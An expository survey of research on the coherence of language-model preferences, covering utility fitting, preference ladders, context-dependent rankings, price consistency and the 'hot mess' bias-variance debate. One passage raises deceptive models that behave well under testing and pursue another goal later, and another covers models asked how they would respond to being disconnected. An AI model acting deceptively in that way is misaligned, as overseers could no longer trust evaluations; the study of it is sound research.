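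Forced choices cannot show whether a model has preference gaps, meaning pairs of options where it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. A model with such a gap still has to answer, and if it always picks the first option, its answers average out to 50% across both orderings, just as they would if it were indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues treat the greater decisiveness of larger models as a sign of completeness, but acknowledge that decisive answers could still be arbitrary.

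### What a good fit can hide

A model's preferences can also be incoherent within every category even when a utility function predicts its choices accurately and few of them form cycles. Suppose a model sorts 500 outcomes into ten equal categories and always ranks the categories the same way, but has arbitrary preferences within each one. About 90% of random pairs will compare outcomes from different categories, and a utility function can predict all of those choices from the ranking of the categories. Even if its predictions for the other pairs are no better than chance, it will be right about 95% of the time overall. Three outcomes can form a cycle only if they all come from the same category, so only about 0.2% of triples would be cyclic.

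Mazeika and colleagues chose many of their pairs because they were informative, so their figures don't apply exactly to this example. But the arithmetic shows why later researchers looked for inconsistencies among closely matched options. A utility function that ranks preventing a war above receiving a mug may reveal little about how the model ranks two health system reforms.

### Seven steps of one feature

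In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models respond consistently when an outcome gets better. They took 100 of the statements from *Utility Engineering* and changed one feature of each to write three worse and three better versions, which gave a seven-step ladder from worst to best. A ladder about a recession, for example, might run from the deepest recession at step 1 to the mildest at step 7. They compared every step with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each.

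If a model picks a moderate recession over some other outcome, it should be at least as likely to pick a milder recession over that outcome. Its win rate should therefore never fall from one step to the next. Ajayi and colleagues give this example of a curve that passes:

0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90.

If the fifth number were 0.48 instead of 0.65, the curve would fail, because the model would choose step 5 less often than step 4. Each model produced 3,000 curves, and its score is the share that passed. Scores averaged 59.5% across 16 model configurations.

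When the researchers asked models to choose between two steps of the same ladder, the models preferred the better one about 97% of the time. Failures on the main test therefore often imply cycles. For example, a model may prefer step 4 to some other statement, that statement to step 5, and step 5 to step 4. Comparing only the steps with one another would miss this cycle.

Letting a model reason in writing before it answered usually raised its score:

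| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

With reasoning, all three sizes of GPT-5.4 improved by at least 17 percentage points, but GLM-4.5 got worse. Reasoning made more difference than size in the GPT-5.4 models, as the smallest with reasoning outscored the largest without it. The middle size outscored the largest both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, about the same as the largest GPT-5.4 with it. These results conflict with the claim that coherence grows with scale, although three sizes of one model family are a small sample. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones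 may make the small ones more consistent.

The scores also varied by subject. With reasoning on, models averaged 89% on ladders about life and species but 39% on those about personal freedom. The first category had only four ladders and the second only three, so much of the difference may come from the particular statements rather than the subject.

The test is very strict, because even one small dip counts as a failure. If a model's true win rates were exactly those in the passing curve above, and its answers varied independently, 20 trials per step would produce at least one dip more than half the time. Chance is probably not the main cause of the failures, though, because the researchers used the setting that makes answers least random, and most win rates were close to 0 or 1. Very small dips may explain the lowest score, 10.1%, which went to a version of GLM-4.5 without assistant training.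 The researchers scored this model from exact probabilities, and the best-fitting rising curves still matched its win rates closely, with an average R² of 0.96.

The test is also lenient because a model passes even if its curve is flat, for example if it always prefers the comparison statement, however good the step. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score at 80%, had notably flat average curves. Opus may rank some outcomes so far apart that no step on the ladder changes its choice, which would be coherent. But its score doesn't mean that it adjusted its choices sensibly in 80% of cases. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which may have helped it.

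### The same choice in a school essay and a Reddit post

Unlike the ladders, which changed the outcomes within one setting, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models the same choices while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task. The 50 outcomes covered human lives, money, animals, AI systems gaining power or resources, world events, and the model's own survival. Each model could write a few hundred words of reasoning before choosing, and Trhlik and colleagues fitted separate utilities for each context.

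The overall ranking barely changed across contexts. The average rank correlation between two contexts was 0.96, and outcomes moved an average of 2.5 places out of 50. However, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts. For the two contexts whose rankings differed most, the average correlation was 0.92 within the world events category but only 0.71 within the human lives category.

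Different models changed their rankings in different categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked human lives in nearly the same order in every context, with a correlation of at least 0.96, but its lowest correlation for money was 0.60 because it ranked debts more favourably when writing for Reddit. Some changes involved more than one category. When writing a school essay, Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

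Exchange rates between outcomes changed more across the five contexts than the overall ranking did. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Rates can change even when the order stays the same. Suppose saving a life has a utility of 2 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1 in a news article, while the utilities are 2.2 and 0.5 in a Reddit post. Saving the life ranks higher both times, but its value relative to the money rises from 2 to 4.4.

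The figure of 2.47 probably overstates how much models' willingness to trade changed. It compares the highest of five estimates with the lowest, and that ratio would be above 1 from noise alone. The average shift between two contexts was smaller, about 1.55-fold. Trhlik and colleagues also define the exchange rate as one outcome's utility divided by another's, with "no change" set at zero, so if an outcome is worth almost nothing, a tiny change in its utility can multiply the ratio many times over. *Utility Engineering* instead finds the quantities of two goods that are equally valuable. When Trhlik and colleagues used large sums of money as the standard, the value of a human life still changed by a factor of nearly two.

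The best evidence that context matters more than wording comes from a related experiment in which the models compared 15 countries on traits such as how interesting their culture is. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced significant differences in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rephrasing the question and 5% for changing the randomness setting.

In these results, the order between categories was the most stable part of the models' preferences, while the order within some categories changed. This complicates the idea that agents are coherent within domains but only loosely coherent between them. Part of the reason is how much the models' valuations of two outcomes differ. They value saving a life and owing $100 so differently that a change of task hardly ever reverses the order, but they value saving a life in one region and saving a life in another similarly enough that a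 small shift can reverse it.

The idea fits better if a domain is a setting, like the store and the workplace in the example of the hour with two prices. Each writing task has its own utility function, and the functions agree on large differences but not on small ones. Broome resolves apparent inconsistencies by including the setting in the description of the outcome. That is hard to do here, because a death is not worse when it appears in a school essay. But the model may be predicting what a typical Reddit post would say instead of judging the outcomes itself. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences change or only its guess about what the user expects.

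### Several rankings in one model

Even within a single task, a model's answers may come from more than one ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. The tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma. They varied the wording, the order and the labels of the options.

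The choices violated strong stochastic transitivity in nearly every case, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. In one example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with random errors can explain the data. Their test rules out errors that follow the same distribution for every item, but *Utility Engineering* allows some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others. Suppose a model always chooses $200 over $100, but its utility for a kayak is noisy. It might choose $100 over the kayak 58% of the time and $200 over the kayak 66% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires it to choose $200 over the kayak every time, but a single ranking with uneven noise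 still fits all three choices. No such ranking fits the choices between the athlete, the executive and the old woman, because the model's majority choices form a cycle.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several transitive rankings, as the adviser with three classrooms did. In their mixture model, ranking k applies with probability πₖ and gives each item i a score θᵢₖ. The chance of choosing i over j is

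Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)],

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), as in the Bradley–Terry model, and αₖ is the chance of ignoring the scores and choosing at random. The method allows up to five rankings and estimates how much weight each one needs.

To summarize the weights, the researchers calculate an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ). Two equally common rankings count as 2, and one ranking with all the weight counts as 1. For human answers to the car dilemmas, the weights were 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives about 2.6. The results for the models were:

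| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City sizes | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97 |

One ranking was enough in eight of the 28 cases, or nine if Qwen 3.6's 1.11 counts as one. Gemma 4 31B was the only model that needed a single ranking for the car dilemmas, where it protected children and pregnant women and sacrificed criminals and executives. It needed about three for jokes, so a model with a single ranking in one domain may need several in another.

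On held-out pairs, the mixture usually predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking. It helped most with the car dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all with jokes and city sizes. The larger numbers in the table are less certain because the fitting procedure recovered up to four rankings well from simulated data but did worse with five, and a few of the fits did not converge properly.

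The results for city sizes suggest that a model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one. Cities have a true order by population, so this difference reflects confusion about Denver. Some of the apparent disagreement over whom to sacrifice may likewise come from reading the same description in different ways. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that correlated errors across comparisons could look like a mixture of rankings.

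### When averaging creates a ranking

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, November 2026) casts doubt on the mixture explanation. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and physical care. Each model judged six groups of examples of differing severity, in two presentation orders, giving 60 sets of choices across the models.

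In 60% of the sets, the majority choices formed a single ranking. If a coin toss decided each of the 21 pairs, the choices would form a consistent ranking of the seven principles only about once in 400 attempts. But only eight sets (13%) followed a ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair, and six of those came from one model, GPT-5.2.

Only 22% of Wasson and colleagues' sets fitted any mixture of rankings. Chawla and colleagues' proposed model is such a mixture, even with its random errors, because a Bradley–Terry chooser behaves as if it drew a new ranking for each choice. It therefore cannot exactly reproduce the other 78%. The two studies used different language models, questions and standards. Wasson and colleagues read the exact probability of each answer from the model and tested each presentation order separately, so a preference for whichever option came first could make a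 set fail. Chawla and colleagues balanced the two orders and asked which description predicted choices better, without requiring a perfect fit.

Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or which choices were inconsistent with a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, physical harm moved from the most serious violation to the second least serious.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious. Their averaged choices also fitted a mixture of rankings, though Gemini's choices did not fit one in any of its 12 separate sets. Averaging can create a ranking because opposite errors cancel out. If one set contains the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A, and another contains the reverse cycle, their average is a tie on every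 pair, and a slight tendency in a third set then decides the order.

*Utility Engineering* also averages a model's answers over the order of the options. This is a sensible way to remove a bias towards the first option, but the resulting utilities describe an average of many answers. A single query presents the options in only one order, so the model may make a choice that the average ranking doesn't predict.

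None of the models in this study reasoned before answering. Reasoning raised most models' scores on the ladders, so these results may understate how consistent the same models can be when they reason.

### Two ways to ask for a price

Choices between two options show only which one is preferred, but some software asks a model for amounts of money, for example to estimate what a customer would pay. Ford, Bahk and colleagues audited such judgments in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026). They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

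The researchers asked for prices in two ways. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $250 for room A, which costs $200, and up to $340 for room B, which costs $260. Room A is then worth $50 more than its price and room B $80 more, so B is the better deal by $30. If the researchers ask how much B's price would have to change to make the two offers equally good, the consistent answer is that it would have to rise by $30. If the model answers that B's price would have to fall by $20, its answers imply opposite choices.

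Ford and colleagues then looked for the set of dollar values that came closest to all of each model's answers. They allowed each item to have any value and assumed only that an offer's utility is the item's value minus its price. For every model, even the best set of values missed some answers by more than sampling error. Depending on the model, the remaining error averaged 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The hotel test used only three rooms at various prices, so its larger error may be due more to the test's design than to the subject of hotels.

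The two ways of asking gave answers that differed by more than chance in 42% to 88% of comparisons, but the answers clearly implied opposite choices in only 2% to 12.5%. Most of the inconsistency was therefore about how much better one offer was, not which was better. An error of a few percent might not matter to someone choosing between flights with very different fares.

Five models failed the test in all nine combinations of domain and customer description. Qwen 3.6 27B failed in only four, but it was not the most consistent model, since its average error for hotels was the largest of all. Its lower number of failures may reflect variable answers, which make it harder for a statistical test to rule out chance.

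The audit had no human comparison group, and people also give inconsistent prices, as the experiments with social security numbers showed. It fitted each domain separately, so it did not test whether a model valued a dollar the same when choosing hotels as when choosing flights. The failures it found are within domains and come from asking for the same value in two forms.

### From choosing an outcome to working for it

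The tests described so far asked about hypothetical outcomes or other people's preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. In one experiment, each model chose between questions of different types, mostly from Quora, and then answered the one it had picked. In another, each model chose between professional tasks from different industries and started work on the one it had picked.

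The models had strong and similar preferences. They favored explaining concepts, for example, and avoided recommending products or making ethical judgments. They agreed more about the questions (the typical rank correlation between two models was about 0.79) than about the professional tasks (about 0.5 to 0.6). Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles, which supports the trend in *Utility Engineering*.

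Choosing a task is different from working harder for a preferred result. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would do better work to bring about outcomes they had ranked highly. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four domains: policies, saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, and saving animals of different species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of choices on pairs left out of the fitting, so the rankings were at least as orderly as those in *Utility Engineering*.

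Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The instructions described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, the model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which version was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

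The version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. Three other changes to the instructions did affect quality:

| Comparison | Wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Direct appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
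| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models could therefore do better work, and the judges could recognize it. A larger difference in utility between the two outcomes didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome.

The models did worse work when the sponsor would fund harmful outcomes, so they did not simply ignore what the sponsor would fund. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that the models had probably learned to refuse during training, so the worse work may reflect that training and not the models' own rankings. The models may also have found the promised funding implausible. A professional who prefers one charity to another might still write equally well for both, so equal quality doesn't prove that the ranking is meaningless.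 But it does mean that researchers can't use a model's ranking of an outcome to predict how hard the model will work towards it.

### Which kinds of coherence models have

The evidence is strongest that models have a broad ranking of very different outcomes when they face forced choices in one format. *Utility Engineering* found such rankings in its larger models, and all five models in the study of writing tasks kept most of their preference order from one task to another. Such rankings are a form of coherence across domains, and studies have established less of it in people, who seldom face such comparisons in experiments. But this is coherence only in the weaker sense of a complete and transitive order, and forced choices make the order look complete even if the model has preference gaps.

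The consistency of finer rankings depends on the model and the domain. GPT-5.2 ranked moral violations consistently in 10 of 12 sets. In the car dilemmas, a single ranking could account for Gemma 4 31B's choices, but it took nearly five to account for DeepSeek-R1 14B's. Reasoning usually improves results on the ladders, though Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest, still failed on a fifth of its curves.

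The evidence is weakest for stable exchange rates. The rates changed with the writing task in all five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested, and the six models in the price audit did not give consistent dollar values even within one domain. These differences suggest that someone could exploit a model by trading with it at its different rates. But none of these experiments offered a model the same trade in two settings with something real at stake, as a money pump would, and no one has yet shown how much a model would lose.

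## Whether more capable agents are more coherent

Larger language models gave more orderly answers in *Utility Engineering*, but on the seven-step ladders the middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest. Writers on AI were already arguing about whether agents become more coherent as they become more capable. If they do, the agent with two prices for an hour should lose that mismatch as it improves; otherwise, even very capable agents could keep such mismatches indefinitely.

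### Consistent pieces that add up

*Agency and Coherence*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, starts from an analogy by Yudkowsky. Someone who does a long calculation without a mistake reaches a true statement about numbers without checking each step against all the numbers there are. Each step follows a local rule, and the rules keep the whole calculation consistent. Yudkowsky thinks training can make choices consistent in the same way. In his view, training that removes enough losses like Alice's from trading apples and oranges in a circle leaves a system whose many small habits approximate a single utility function, even if no part of the system contains that function.

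The post also argues from selection, using a hypothetical population of things that copy themselves, each with random reflexes that turn one situation into another. Some turn A into B, B into C and C back into A, so they end up where they started. Those that never go in circles more often reach situations that help them reproduce, so they become common. They can then exploit the incoherent ones, which previously fell into traps only by accident. Most AI systems train without such rivals, so the pressure on them is likely to be gentler, according to the post. Grace also expects some pressure towards coherence.

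One commenter objected that coherence can require more resources than it is worth. For example, one agent might never err and take one second per step, while another errs on 1% of steps but takes 0.99 seconds. The faster agent completes 68 steps without an error slightly more than half the time (0.99⁶⁸ ≈ 0.505), so it usually wins any race of up to that length.

The arithmetic analogy works better within a domain than between domains. Two people who calculate correctly can't contradict each other, because they are describing the same numbers. But no shared fact determines the prices an agent puts on an hour at the store and an hour at work. Alice's losses all come out of one pile of apples, while an agent's choices in two domains may not affect the same score. If they don't, training can't remove an inconsistency between the domains.

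### Values that stay contextual

The pseudonymous writer DragonGod defends the opposite position in *Contra "Strong Coherence"* and *Is "Strong Coherence" Anti-Natural?* (2023). An agent is strongly coherent, in these posts, if it chooses whatever maximizes the expected value of one fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod argues that capable agents will not become like this, for two reasons:

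1. Nobody knows how to design a highly intelligent system directly. Such systems come from searches like natural selection or neural network training, which keep whatever ways of thinking went with success in the past. The resulting values depend on context and can change, much as shard theory describes.
2. A system with values like these won't turn itself into a maximizer of one fixed function, because doing so would destroy most of what it values. DragonGod would refuse a pill with that effect.

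Mammals are the main evidence for the first premise. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet mammals came to value play, friendship and love for their own sake. *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* raises a related doubt about the usual picture of an advanced AI, in which the system relies entirely on learned skills to pursue a separate final goal that nothing it learns can alter. An agent that already had such a goal would protect it, but that doesn't explain how it would acquire one.

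Some commenters thought a capable agent would reorganize its disordered contextual influences into something closer to a utility function to get more of what it wants. They said humans haven't done this because humans can't rewrite themselves. DragonGod answered that this assumes the point in dispute. Others noted that even an agent that didn't change its own values could build a separate system that scores every plan against a fixed goal. DragonGod's second premise doesn't rule that out, and the first rules it out only as long as nobody knows how to design such a system.

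Another commenter proposed a middle position, in which an agent learns to keep its contextual values from interfering with one another. It fixes the inconsistencies it notices among things it currently cares about, but it doesn't become a maximizer everywhere, because that would mean giving up preferences it already has. This is the most plausible of the three views. An agent that keeps losing $20 on an hour has a reason to fix that loss, but no comparable reason to adopt one exchange rate for everything it might ever choose.

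### Humans, ants and other animals

One commenter replied to DragonGod that humans, the most capable animals, are also the most coherent. The commenter argued that people have a conscious "outer loop" that can overrule individual drives, so someone who makes a public commitment can ignore many immediate desires for the sake of it. The commenter asked why, if capability and coherence have risen together so far, the trend would stop at humans. DragonGod replied that the weight of each human value still varies with context, so no fixed weighted sum of them describes a person. The commenter also anticipated the objection that people may simply be better than cats at pursuing an equally disorderly set of goals.

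The same commenter wrote a mock debate between an ant and a human. The ant boasts that it has one simple goal, feeding the queen. The human answers that this is a habit rather than a goal, because the ant would stop as soon as someone moved it elsewhere, whereas a person can find many routes to the same end.

Counting inconsistent choices won't settle whether more capable agents are more coherent. A more capable agent can have preferences in more domains, so it can contradict itself more often even if it handles each comparison better. Some of the undergraduates choosing snacks violated GARP and the worms choosing bacteria did not, but the undergraduates could also compare snacks with books, holidays and hours of work. An agent with preferences in three domains has three pairs of domains to keep consistent, and one with preferences in thirty has 435.

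### A survey of judgments

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) tried to test the relationship between intelligence and coherence by asking people who had worked in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those six were asked to consider how well a single fixed utility function explained the entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals were, and how far it avoided being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". The raters didn't know the hypothesis.

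One group of people ranked living creatures, organizations and machine learning models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. At the same estimated intelligence, the models ranked well below living creatures in coherence. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein suggests that they may have understood the question differently. People may also see less order in an animal whose plans they can't follow, so crows could seem less coherent than sea anemones even if the two are equally coherent.

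Commenters on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the post that reported the survey, suspected that raters had taken coherence to mean simplicity. An oak tree is easy to describe, but it would die of thirst if it could get water only by pulling a lever. The result for organizations might also come from which ones people remember. If organizations become well known by being either clever or single-minded, a list of well-known organizations will leave out those that are neither. The two traits would then look negatively correlated on the list even if they were unrelated in general.

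A less coherent agent does not necessarily have less effect on the world. Sohl-Dickstein suggests thinking of an agent's effectiveness as its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies half of it coherently has an effectiveness of 50. One commenter made the same point using amoebas as an example. People are much less coherent than amoebas but still kill huge numbers of them when they clean a drain.

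### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein helped to replace these judgments with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same tasks many times and asked whether their failures were consistent. Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. For squared errors,

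error = bias² + variance.

One measure of incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model fails the same way every time and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

One of their tasks was to repair software, with automatic tests to check the result. If a model passes a test with probability p, the error on that test is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The ratio of variance to error is therefore just p. Now take two systems that each face ten tests:

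| System | Passes every time | Passes sometimes | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 tests | 5 tests, 80% of the time | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Second | 2 tests | 8 tests, 50% of the time | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

The first system scores as more incoherent, although the second makes four times as many errors and its results vary more. If the second system improved from 50% to 80% on its eight unreliable tests, its variance would fall from 0.20 to about 0.13, but its incoherence would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. The ratio describes what kind of errors remain and does not measure how many there are.

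### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. Besides the software repairs, the tasks included science questions from the GPQA test, the MMLU exam, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. On one safety question, which the researchers picked as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt.

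In all these kinds of task, models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also split each model's attempts at the same question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent.

Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced incoherence more, because the variance of an average of E independent answers is 1/E of the variance of a single answer. An agent acting in the world often can't use this method, because it can't average actions such as sending an email.

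The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy MMLU questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Larger Gemma 3 models were also somewhat less consistent on the hardest questions, but larger Llama 3 models were not.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned which point to aim for faster than they learned to follow a long path towards it reliably.

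### What the critics said and what changed

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM objected to the paper's use of the word "incoherence", which ordinarily means failing to pursue goals consistently. The paper instead measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance. By this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely incoherent even though it is hardly ever wrong, and a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent. RobertM also thought the paper overstated its results on model size, since incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments.

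The measure also differs from coherence of preferences. If the agent with two prices makes the same two trades every time, its errors have no variance, so its incoherence is 0, but it still loses $20 a round. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random, so their moves vary from game to game even though they are consistently trying to win.

Another critic accepted the correlation with reasoning length but questioned whether it reflects a property of the models. Some questions may allow a short plausible argument for only one answer but long plausible arguments for several. Longer attempts at those questions would then produce more varied answers, whichever model made them. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out, because the question itself would cause the pattern.

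A further objection, that variance should account for a larger share of error on harder tasks because they produce more mistakes, is less convincing. A model can be consistently wrong about something hard, and that counts as bias. If longer software tasks simply lowered the pass rate on every test by the same amount, the ratio would fall, as the formula above implies, so its rise with task length is a real finding about how these models fail.

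Two of the researchers replied to RobertM. One agreed that the word had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. Much of the revised paper now uses "error-incoherence". The accompanying blog post originally claimed that "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence", according to an earlier copy of RobertM's critique. Hägele and colleagues' revised version reads "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent".

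The other researcher defended the main argument. The survey and the small networks, two of the three kinds of evidence on capability, show incoherence rising with capability, and the result for longer tasks is very robust. AI companies work hard to reduce errors, but they aren't trying to change the mix of bias and variance in those errors. Trends in small systems have often continued in much larger ones, so the researcher trusts these trends more than thought experiments about superintelligence.

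RobertM also complained that the paper assumes there are no deceptive models, which behave well during testing and pursue another goal later. The researcher replied that such a model would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted, which is bias. That is true if the measurements include situations where the model pursues its own goal, but measurements taken only where it behaves well would show neither bias nor variance.

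The paper offers a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Systems that steadily optimize one fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems that change over time. RobertM answered, borrowing a reply from Claude, that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, which training produces easily. The researcher agreed and said the point was that almost any useful property takes work to instil. The argument therefore gives no reason to think coherence is harder to train than grammar.

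### Finishing a long task

AI agents can now finish much longer tasks than they could when Hägele and colleagues did this research in the summer of 2025. If any slip ruins a task, an agent that slips on 1% of steps will finish a 69-step task about half the time. To do as well on a 690-step task, it must slip on only 0.1% of steps, or learn to notice and repair its mistakes. Agents that finish longer tasks must therefore be more reliable in absolute terms. But consistent mistakes may have become rarer too, so the share of error that comes from variance could have risen or fallen.

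Several critics thought this progress made the paper's premise absurd, since companies openly compete to build agents that stay on task for longer. One commenter on RobertM's post traced the disagreement to two meanings of coherence. "Absolute coherence" is the ability to direct many actions towards one task. "Relative coherence" is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could if slightly rearranged. Google, for example, can do far more now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but its departments probably work against each other more often.

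Neither meaning is the same as having preferences that fit one scale of value. An agent that spends two weeks rebuilding a shop's website would never finish if it sacrificed clarity for speed every morning and reversed the decision every afternoon. Long tasks therefore push an agent towards consistent trade-offs, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts, but only within the task. The shop's owner may also have settled those trade-offs by asking for a fast site. Next month another client may ask for the clearest site possible, whatever its speed, and the agent can do that job equally well. Neither job requires the agent to weigh one client's speed against the other's clarity.

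This changes if both jobs draw on the same limited supply of computing time, because the agent would then be like the hospital administrator with one budget. More capable agents are therefore most likely to become coherent across domains when people put them in charge of budgets that span those domains.

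## What local coherence means for keeping parties aligned

People who put an AI system in charge of a shared budget want its trade-offs to suit them. A common approach is to have the system maximize the person's utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this preference matching and argues that it works only for narrow tasks. A person whose preferences are coherent only within domains has no single utility function to match. A less demanding goal is for each party to act acceptably by the other's standards in the situations they face. Two parties can do this for years without sharing a scale of value, but they may fail the first time a new kind of choice comes up.

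### A unit of risk for 30 hours

Suppose the owner of a building firm lets an AI system plan its jobs. A unit of risk is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a job kills someone. The owner and the planner both prefer less risk to more and shorter jobs to longer ones, so they agree on how to rank jobs by safety alone or by speed alone. But the planner will accept a unit of risk to save 10 hours, while the owner will accept it only to save 100 hours. If a job takes h hours and carries r units of risk, the planner tries to minimize h + 10r, but the owner wants to minimize h + 100r.

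In the first year, the planner gets four chances to save time by taking on a unit of risk. They would save 4, 7, 150 and 300 hours. It turns down the first two and takes the others, as the owner would have done. Then a job comes up in which a unit of risk would save 30 hours. The planner takes it and counts a gain of 20 hours, but by the owner's standard it is a loss of 70. The two had always disagreed about trades that would save between 10 and 100 hours, but none came up in the first year.

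A few questions about trades between safety and speed would have revealed the difference, which more tests within either domain would not have done. The planner's first four choices show that its rate lies between 7 and 150 hours. Because that rate is stable, asking about a trade near 32 hours narrows the range to a factor of less than 5, and two more well-chosen questions narrow it to a factor of about 1.5.

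Now suppose the owner has no settled rate. The owner would refuse to take a unit of risk for less than 10 hours and accept it for more than 100, but has a preference gap in between. A designer could give the planner any rate from 10 to 100 without contradicting the owner, but the planner would then have firm preferences where the owner has none. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a system like this would steer people towards some outcomes before they had decided which were better. If the owner's comparisons form a cycle instead, no rate fits them all. And if the planner is also coherent only within domains, the two can match in every domain and still have no basis for deciding about the 30 hours.

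### Whether trust needs coherent values

Ajayi and colleagues argue that we can trust an agent only if its values are reasonable and coherent. Reasonable values fall within the range a pluralistic society can accept. Coherence matters because trust requires prediction. If we can't use an agent's choice in one situation to predict its choice in another, we can't rely on it in the second. They conclude that coherence is probably necessary for AI systems to act safely in situations unlike their training.

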